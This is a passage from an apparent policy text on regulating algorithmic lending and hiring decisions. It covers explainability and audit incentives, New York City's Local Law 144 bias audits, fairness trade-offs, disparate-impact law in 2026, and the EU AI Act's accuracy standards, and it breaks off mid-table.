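In a simplified version, losses are squared distances from the regulator's ideal model, *r*. The lender's preferred model is *l*, and *hidden* is whatever a short description misses.

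Loss if only simple models are legal = |hidden part of *r*|²

Loss if complex models are legal but the description must match the regulator's = |hidden part of (*l* − *r*)|²

Requiring simple models is better only when the regulator's ideal is easier to describe than its disagreement with the lender. This would be true if the lender's aims were very different from the regulator's, or if simple models predicted almost as well as complex ones, as Rudin thinks they often do.

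Most explanation tools identify the variables that account for most of a model's behaviour on average. Blattner and colleagues call these tools agnostic and recommend targeted ones, which look at the variables where the lender's and regulator's interests are most likely to diverge. Suppose that payment history and two other variables account for 90 percent of the variation in a lender's scores, while the borrower's postcode accounts for only 2 percent of it but most of the gap between racial groups. An agnostic tool would report payment history and the other two variables to the regulator and omit the postcode.

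The choice might look like this if simple models lose 9 units and the total disagreement between lender and regulator is worth 4 (the losses are invented).

| Rule | Part of the disagreement the regulator can correct | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only simple models | All of it | 9 |
| No rule | None | 4 |
| Complex models, agnostic description | 1 | 3 |
| Complex models, targeted description | 3 | 1 |

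In this example, requiring simple models is worse than having no rule. If the disagreement were worth 40 and the targeted description could correct only 30 of it, requiring simple models would be the best of the four options.

The researchers then used the credit records to simulate a lender and a regulator, and checked the results on borrowers who were not in the model's training data. In one simulation, the regulator wanted similar approval rates for minority and other applicants.

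| Rule for the lender | Gap in approval rates, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No rule | 4.5 |
| Simple regression only | about 3.5 |
| Complex model, agnostic description | 0.9 |
| Complex model, targeted description | close to 0 |

The complex models still predicted risk well under these conditions, so the lender and the regulator both did better than with the simple regression. A second simulated regulator, which wanted scores that would remain reliable in a recession, also got its best results from a targeted description.

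The simulations assume a lender that obeys the limits and doesn't try to get around them. The paper describes this as a version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask problem, in which an agent shifts effort away from whatever the principal cannot see. A lender that knew which variables the regulator examined could shift the unequal treatment to other variables. Targeting leaves less unequal treatment to shift, but only if the regulator has correctly guessed where the conflict lies.

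In this theory, a regulator also receives the explanations and can compare thousands of decisions. A refused applicant sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the reason on the notice is true. Better notices may help her with her next application, but they are a weak check on the lender.

In a later chapter, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, argue that a regulator can test a trained model before the lender uses it on anyone, which was never possible with human judgment. A loan officer's policy exists only in her decisions, so a regulator can only restrict what she considers beforehand or examine the results afterwards. Results also depend on luck, such as who applies and whether a recession follows, so judging a lender on them may punish bad luck instead of a bad model. Testing a model is expensive, however, because the regulator may need the training data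 and staff who can analyse them. German supervisors approved banks' capital models before use and still missed the underreporting, so access to a model does not guarantee that the regulator will find what is wrong with it.

### Lenders that prefer to be hard to explain

Blattner and colleagues take it as given that the regulator sees only part of the model. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, let the firm choose how much can be seen. Their firm picks a level of explainability *x* and a probability *p* that its algorithm obeys the law, so as to minimise

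*C*(*x*) + *Ψ*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *p*) × *m* × *η*(*x*) × *F*

*C* is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it would naturally be, including any lost accuracy. *Ψ* is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because a firm that understands its algorithm can find and fix problems sooner. The last term is the expected fine, which is the product of the chance of misconduct, the chance *m* of an audit, the chance *η* that the audit finds the misconduct, and the fine *F*.

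If explainability has no effect on whether audits succeed, the threat of audits always leads the firm to invest in explainability, because understanding its own algorithm is a cheap way to avoid fines. This incentive can weaken or reverse when explainability also helps the auditor. Suppose the chance of misconduct is 10 percent, the regulator audits half of all firms, and the fine is $10 million. If a more explainable model raises the audit's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent, the expected fine rises from $200,000 to $300,000. The firm will make its model more explainable only if that saves it more than $100,000 elsewhere. Otherwise, it may even profit from making the model more obscure than it would have been without a regulator, which Lambin and Raizonville call obfuscation.

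A higher fine can make this worse. With a $50 million fine, the same improvement in explainability adds $500,000 to the expected fine if the chance of misconduct doesn't change. A higher fine should also make the firm more careful, so the net effect depends on which response is stronger.

Requiring firms to publish how explainable their models are does not always help. A regulator may reasonably take high explainability as a sign of a well-run firm and audit it less, which rewards the firm. But the regulator may also target explainable firms because its audits are more likely to succeed there. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. Where it dominates, firms invest less in explainability once they have to disclose it. In those cases, Lambin and Raizonville suggest setting a minimum standard of explainability or leaving firms alone.

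The paper's argument is theoretical, and its only data are a few background figures. One comes from a McKinsey survey of 2,360 people about their organisations, in which 39 percent recognised a risk from lack of explainability and 21 percent said they were actively addressing it. The paper also opens with a well-known diagram of accuracy falling as explainability rises. Rudin had called an earlier version of that diagram fictional because its curve did not come from measurements. The argument about obfuscation does not depend on the diagram, as it requires only that a firm gain something from being hard to inspect.

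The two models have conflicting implications for regulators, because the audits that make complex models acceptable to Blattner and colleagues could lead firms to build more obscure ones. The conflict is smaller if the audit does not rely on the firm's help. The targeted description is a regression of the model's scores on a few variables, which a regulator can calculate from inputs and outputs without understanding the trees inside. A lender gains little from an obscure model if the regulator can demand its scores. It gains more when the only check is to read the lender's own explanation, as with a refusal notice.

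### The right to an explanation in Europe

Data protection law entitles European applicants to more information than American ones. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Since a December 2023 ruling on the German credit bureau Schufa, a score from an outside company can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

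On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on how much information is meaningful. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining the assessment, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which for the applicant in the example might be "with an income of $40,000 we would have approved you". An American lender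 could give only "income" as the reason.

The court rejected any general rule on trade secrets that would favour either side. A company that wants to withhold information from an applicant must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The company therefore no longer decides alone how much it can keep secret, though it still chooses the model and the method of explanation.

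Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from whoever uses the system, which in lending is usually the lender. A person adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the data protection right, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as when a loan officer follows a model's recommendation. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which set a start date of 20 November 2026, may already provide much of it. The directive lets borrowers whose assessment involved automated processing demand an explanation from the lender, give their own view and ask for a human to review the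 decision.

None of these European rules prescribes how to draw reasons from a model with hundreds of interacting inputs. A lender in Vienna can choose between Shapley values and counterfactuals, although the court's suggestion gives it some reason to prefer counterfactuals. If the applicant disputes the explanation, a data protection authority or a judge can examine the basis for it.

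## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use hiring software to publish figures showing how often the software favours each sex and race. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. No government had previously required bias audits of commercial software. The city does not give applicants rejected by the software a right to an explanation, as European applicants have when a lender refuses them.

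The council set no minimum result that hiring software must achieve in a bias audit. An employer whose software selects men at five times the rate of women can publish that figure and keep using the software without violating Local Law 144. The council therefore left employers to decide how to balance picking the applicants a tool rates highest against selecting similar shares of each group. It relied on publicity and older discrimination laws to influence their decisions.

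### What an audit measures

The law covers software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify applicants, and that substantially assists or replaces a human's judgment. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached another way. If two employers use the same product, the law may cover only one of them, because coverage depends on how much weight each gives the output.

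According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either, but needs no licence. The vendor has no duties under the law, although it usually built the tool and holds the training data. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

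The auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes to the next stage, and then compares it with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

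An audit that compares the shares of each group scoring above the median can understate the gap among top scorers. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55 percent of the higher group and 45 percent of the lower group score above the median, so the audit ratio is 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it interviews about 12.2 percent of the higher group and 7.8 percent of the lower group, a ratio of 0.64.

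Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool, even if those users hire for different jobs. An employer that selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.5. If the other users selected 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, the pooled ratio is 0.95. The overall accuracy figure for pulse oximeters could hide errors on dark skin in the same way.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The city sets no test for statistical significance and no requirements for the artificial data that auditors can use when real data are scarce. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell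 and González Sendino list problems with the required data and metrics. They work for Eticas, which developed software to help employers comply with the law, so they have a stake in the subject as well as first-hand knowledge of it.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies issued in 1978. The EEOC enforces federal law against workplace discrimination. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group rate.

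The legal doctrine behind this is called disparate impact. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) traces it to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the Supreme Court held that a job requirement can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. Duke Power had required a high school diploma and test scores for its better jobs without showing that either had much to do with the work. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

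A ratio below 0.8 does not settle whether a hiring practice is legal. The employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer proves this, the employee can still win by identifying an alternative with less impact that the employer refused to adopt.

The rule of thumb is crude when the number of applicants is very small or very large. An employer that picks five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but choosing one more woman in place of one man would have made the ratio 1. An employer that picks 50 percent of 10,000 men and 42 percent of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.84, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The guidelines allow for both situations. New York's council required employers to publish the same ratio but did not adopt the threshold.

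### Why "fair" is not one goal

An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects applicants from different groups, without accounting for whether those applicants are qualified. An employer might care more about precision, the share of selected applicants who are qualified, because equal precision means a score is equally reliable for both groups. A qualified applicant cares about recall, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects. People who lose a place to someone less able may look at the false positive rate, the share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects.

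Two mathematical results show that a tool usually cannot equalise all of these. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered scores that give each person's probability of some outcome, and three conditions:

- Among people with a score of 60 percent, 60 percent in each group should turn out to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
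- People who have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome should have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or both groups have the same base rate, which is the share of the group that has the outcome.

Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). She was examining COMPAS, software that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as White people to get a high-risk score. The software's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both statements could be true, and that one led to the other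 when the groups were rearrested at different rates. Her formula, in the terms of a hiring tool, is:

*false positive rate* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *precision*) / *precision* × *recall*

where *p* is the base rate, here the share of applicants who are qualified. The formula comes from counting people. The tool selects a share *p* × *recall* of all applicants who are qualified. For each of these, it also selects (1 − *precision*) / *precision* unqualified ones. Dividing by the unqualified share of applicants, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate.

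Suppose a tool has 80 percent precision and 70 percent recall for both groups, but half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B is.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified | 1,000 | 400 |
| Qualified and selected | 700 | 280 |
| Unqualified and selected | 175 | 70 |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Share of all applicants selected | 43.75% | 17.5% |

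The formula again gives false positive rates of 1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.044 for group B, so an unqualified member of group A is four times as likely to be selected as an unqualified member of group B. The impact ratio is 17.5 / 43.75 = 0.4, half the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, although the tool is equally precise for both groups and selects the same share of qualified members from each. Even a perfect tool would select 50 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B, and the ratio would still be 0.4.

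To reach 0.8, the employer could select 700 people from group B instead of 350. Only 400 members of the group are qualified, so at least 300 of those selected would be unqualified, and precision for group B would be at most 57 percent. The employer could instead select half as many people from group A. At the same precision, it would then turn away 65 percent of the qualified people in group A and 30 percent of those in group B.

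The size of this mathematical conflict depends on the base rates, and the employer decides how to measure them. If applicants count as "qualified" when managers gave similar past employees high ratings, and those managers underrated group B, then part of the gap between a half and a fifth is an error in the data. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked down those containing the word "women's". Employers also rarely find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

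A law that only told employers to be fair would let each choose the definition of fairness that made its software look best, which Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, calls "fairness hacking". Local Law 144 limits this by fixing the metric, which is based on selection rates. However, when base rates differ between groups, equalizing selection rates conflicts with accuracy more than other fairness measures do, and the published audits need not report accuracy. A reader who sees a selection-rate ratio of 0.4 cannot tell whether the tool is biased or is accurate and applied to groups with different qualifications.

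### What employers published

Few employers published anything at first. In *NYC AI Audit Law*, Fleischer-Black could find only five companies' results in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students then searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes per employer looking at company websites and job listings, as a determined applicant might.

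| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The researchers say the figures cannot show that the other 95 percent were breaking the law. Some employers may not have used such software, or may have relied on it too little for the law to apply. Others may not have heard of the law, or may have been waiting for an auditor. Some may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. An employer that wrongly decides the law does not apply to it is breaking the law, but outsiders cannot distinguish that employer from one that decided correctly. The researchers call this null compliance.

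They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had complied by no longer using its tools for jobs in the city. These replies show that employers were using the discretion the city had given them, but not whether they used it honestly. The sample also leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants.

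Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 13 different published reports were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, if not most, fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and taken it down before the students began. If employers withhold bad results, the published audits can look good even when many tools fail.

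Employers had a reason to publish selectively. A company that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it under Title VII. Keeping the audit private risks a city fine of at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. The researchers thought an employer might reasonably fear a federal lawsuit more. The audit requirement therefore conflicted with lawyers' advice, because the council had made employers publish evidence against themselves without protecting those who did.

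The reports also used the 2 percent exemption to omit 20 percent of the required ratios, mostly those for indigenous groups. An employer that hires very few Native Americans may never have to report how its software treats them. Some of this conduct is box-ticking, since an audit that applicants cannot find or understand changes little. Nobody knows whether the law made hiring less discriminatory, because there are no comparable figures from before it took effect.

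### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It also reports that when the comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 helpline, 75 percent of their calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

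These findings are better evidence of poor compliance than the students' search, because the 32 companies had posted audits, so nobody had to guess whether the law covered them. But the comptroller's 17 items were only potential violations, involving, for example, the auditor's independence, the data, and where the company had posted the results. The review provides no evidence about companies that posted no audit.

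The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without them. Since applicants seldom know that software has scored them, a system that relies on complaints will miss most violations.

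Enforcement may become tougher. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani has increased the department's budget and staff, and that its new research division can support more complex investigations. The department's commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In an October speech, he presented a plan for regulating AI that emphasized enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, though it also lists pricing and subscriptions among the department's priorities.

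### Whether fairness costs accuracy in practice

The theorem says nothing about how large the conflict is at a real employer. Researchers disagree about that, partly because they measure fairness differently.

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used Florida court records to simulate rules for detaining defendants before trial. They estimated that detaining equal shares of Black and White defendants would have raised violent crime by 9 percent compared with detaining those with the highest risk scores. Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani found almost no tradeoff between fairness and accuracy in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021), which covered projects in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety. When they equalised recall,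 so that people who needed help had the same chance of getting it whatever their group, the programmes still reached about as many people in need.

These results are compatible. In the example above, equal recall required no loss of accuracy, while equal selection rates meant choosing many unqualified people or rejecting many qualified ones. The second result also has limited use for American employers, because Rodolfa and colleagues achieved it by using different score thresholds for different groups. The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

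Paul Sackett and colleagues reassessed decades of studies of how well selection methods predict job performance in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with performance, compared with 0.31 for tests of general mental ability. A well-known earlier review had put both at 0.51. Black applicants scored on average 0.79 standard deviations below White applicants on the tests, but 0.23 below in the interviews.

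If scores are bell-shaped and an employer sets a cut-off that half of White applicants pass, about 21 percent of Black applicants pass the test and 41 percent pass the interview, giving impact ratios of 0.43 and 0.82. On these averages, an employer that switched from tests to interviews would improve both accuracy and fairness. But interviewing 5,000 applicants costs far more than scoring them with software, so for many employers the conflict is between fairness and cost rather than fairness and accuracy. For a more selective job that only a fifth of White applicants passed, the interview would also fail the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of about 0.71.

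### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

American law partly settles how much accuracy an employer must give up to reduce adverse impact. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer that has to validate a selection method should also investigate alternatives and, if two methods are about equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact.

Software makes this search much easier, because a developer can train hundreds of models on the same data with different inputs and settings. Emily Black, Logan Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that many of these models will be about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups, and that companies should have a duty to look for the less discriminatory ones. Four invented models show what this duty would achieve.

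| Model | Hires who perform well | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.1% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 78.0% | 0.70 |

A company that cares only about performance, and stops at the first model that works well, might use model 1. One that does not search at all might use model 4, which is less accurate and less fair than model 2. A duty to search would lead either company to use model 2. In effect, it makes companies find the tradeoff curve and give up tiny amounts of accuracy when doing so makes the model much fairer. It does not settle the choice between models 2 and 3, and it does not move the curve, so it is not innovation in the sense used here.

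Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas, who had also worked on the paper that proposed the duty, set out the limits of such a search in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). A model that looks fairer on past applicants may not be fairer on new ones, so a company has to check it on data it did not use in the search. When groups have different base rates, only some combinations of accuracy and selection rates are possible. Finding the best model is also computationally hard in general, so a company can seldom prove that no better alternative exists. But a court needs only an alternative that is clearly better than what the company used, and the researchers accept that searches can often find one.

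It is harder to settle how close two models' accuracy must be to count as "about equal." The lender Upstart agreed in 2020 to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine the fairness of its AI lending model. Relman Colfax identified models that it thought might be less discriminatory, but the review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether Upstart should adopt one, given the possible loss of accuracy. Both sides had expert staff and access to the model, but neither could cite a numerical threshold in the law.

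Local Law 144 does not require employers to look for a less biased hiring tool. An employer could use its yearly audit to compare several tools, but the city requires an audit only of the one it already uses.

### Disparate impact and state AI laws in 2026

New York's council relied on federal discrimination law to give the published ratios some force, and the federal government is now trying to withdraw that support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the commission's interpretation of Title VII, including the 1978 guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the department's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the main reason was that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate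 by race to avoid liability for unequal results.

The worked example shows that this concern has some basis. The quickest way to raise a ratio from 0.4 to 0.8 is to select by group, which Title VII prohibits. But an employer can also raise the ratio by finding a better interview or a fairer model, without treating any applicant differently because of race, so the pressure need not lead to discrimination. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine on similar grounds in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), writing that it tests whether any screening device measures what the job requires.

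Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the EEOC rescinded two documents nearly 40 years old on 30 June. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. If the proposal covers the 1978 guidelines, employers will lose both the four-fifths rule and the written instruction to look for alternatives. The Justice Department's opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional did not change Title VII, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive the opinion. A rejected applicant can still sue and propose an alternative, but in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*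 (2026), Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the department's arguments in court.

If the EEOC will not act, employers with poor ratios have less to fear from publishing them under Local Law 144, so more of them may do so. But they also have less reason to improve the ratios.

Illinois has gone further than New York City. Since 1 January 2026 it has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to tell workers when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The ban covers discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination, so an employer there can be liable for a result that New York City only requires it to publish.

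Colorado planned the broadest American law of this kind. Its 2024 act would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, including hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Companies would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year, which made the act largely a management-based rule. The law would have presumed that a company that did all this had taken reasonable care. Colorado would have put into statute much the same presumption that Edelman saw judges adopting in civil rights cases.

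Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then rewrote it before it took effect. The amended law, which starts on 1 January 2027, replaces the general duty of care mainly with notices, the correction of wrong data and human review. Rejected applicants in Colorado will not learn the selection rate for people like them, which applicants in New York City can look up if the employer has decided that the city's law applies.

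## Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

Colorado's legislators dropped their general duty of care before it took effect. The European Union has postponed, but kept, an equally general duty in its AI Act of 2024. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use. The Act sets no numerical level for any of the three.

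Accuracy is, roughly, how well a system does its job. Robustness is how well it keeps doing the job when conditions are worse than expected, for example when a photograph is blurred or someone has tampered with it. Cybersecurity overlaps with robustness when the disturbance is an attack. Accuracy and robustness can conflict, because training a model to withstand disturbed inputs often makes it slightly worse on ordinary ones. The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, has to balance the two.

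The duty covers AI systems for listed uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and policing. It also covers AI that is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if product law requires an outside assessment. Separate rules cover the most advanced general-purpose models.

### Who decides what is appropriate

EU product law usually states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. Under the European Commission's request for AI standards, authorities must presume that a provider complies with the Act if it follows standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, as far as those standards cover the Act's requirements. A provider may choose not to follow the standards, but it must then show compliance by other means.

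Parliament and the member states' ministers chose the word "appropriate" without defining it. The European Commission then asked for standards in ten areas, including accuracy and robustness (*General FAQ*). *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) reports that the request explained accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, which providers had to judge in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission left the standards bodies to decide what "appropriate" meant.

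Those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations from 34 countries, which set up a joint committee on AI. In May 2026 they circulated a draft standard, *AI Risk Management*. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The provider's management writes a policy for setting the criteria, much as it does under ISO 14971 for medical devices. An annex discusses criteria for interference with fundamental rights, so a company may have to decide, for example, how much interference with a job applicant's right to equal treatment is acceptable.

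The Act therefore leaves the decision almost entirely to the provider. The provider must list the accuracy measures it used, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. For the listed uses, it then usually declares its own system compliant. Only some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. National authorities can check this documentation later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

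Makers of products such as medical devices more often face an outside assessor. But some product laws let manufacturers skip the assessment if they follow harmonised standards. They can still skip it for a product containing AI, provided they also follow standards covering all the AI requirements. A standard that sets no level of accuracy could then replace an outside judgment about whether the AI is accurate enough.

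### The standards and dates in December 2026

| Subject | Standard | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened in August 2026 |
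| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened in August 2026 |

EN 18286 is the only one of these standards that the committee has finished. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, it mainly supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A company that follows the standard can show that it is organised to produce a good system, but gains no presumption that the system is accurate or robust enough.

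Formally, the work on accuracy and robustness has returned to an earlier stage. The committee had combined them in one draft, and *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), from Serbia's standards body, ISS, lists 6 January 2026 as the close of comments on it. By July the committee had reorganised the series. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), the list of main projects on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité, shows Part 2 as transparency and has no entry for general standards on accuracy or robustness. DIN, the German standards body, opened projects for the two new parts on 4 August, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* entries for accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector. It has to cover both exam marking and cancer detection, so it can hardly set a minimum score.

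The cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282*, was released for comment on 7 May 2026, according to its iTeh Standards page. The work is well behind schedule. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline published by the Council of the European Union, and the Commission later moved it to August 2026.

Lawmakers responded by postponing the rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing late standards and the late appointment of national authorities. The rules for the listed uses, due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

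A system already on sale by the relevant date is exempt from the rules until its provider significantly changes its design. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning, even if the new design would be more accurate.

No provider has yet had to comply with Article 15, so nobody can say whether it will produce innovation, box-ticking or a race to the bottom. The evidence so far consists of the article's wording, the draft standards and research on the technology.

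### Four choices behind one accuracy figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices a provider must make before it can say a system is accurate enough. Their running example is software that checks photographs of moles for melanoma, and they begin with an app whose maker claimed 99.8 percent accuracy.

Melanoma is so rare that a detector could have high accuracy without finding any cases. If it screened 100,000 people, 200 of whom had melanoma, and flagged no one, it would be 99.8% accurate.

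| | Always answers "no melanoma" | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 0 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 0 | 9,980 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 90.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 95% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | No one flagged | 1.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% |

The useless detector is right about all 99,800 healthy people, so its 200 mistakes barely lower its accuracy. The working detector scores almost ten points lower because it raises many false alarms. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of healthy people correctly cleared, corrects for the rarity of the disease. The advertised app may have been useful, but its advertised accuracy could not rule out that it was useless.

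**Choosing a measure** is the first of the four choices. Like setting the cut-off for diagnostic software, it requires deciding how bad each kind of error is. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad. Balanced accuracy does not establish their relative harm either. The working detector in the table is better than the useless one only if a missed melanoma is more than about 53 times as bad as a false alarm. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that some people deny any such ratio exists, because they don't think a death can be weighed against a clinic's workload.

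**Balancing several measures** can hide the same judgment inside a formula. Engineers often combine precision *P* and recall *R* in an F-score:

*F*β = (1 + β²) × *P* × *R* / (β² × *P* + *R*)

A β of 1 treats the two equally, and higher values favour recall. Take two detectors tested on people who include 100 melanoma patients.

| | Cautious detector | Eager detector |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 60 | 90 |
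| False alarms | 60 | 360 |
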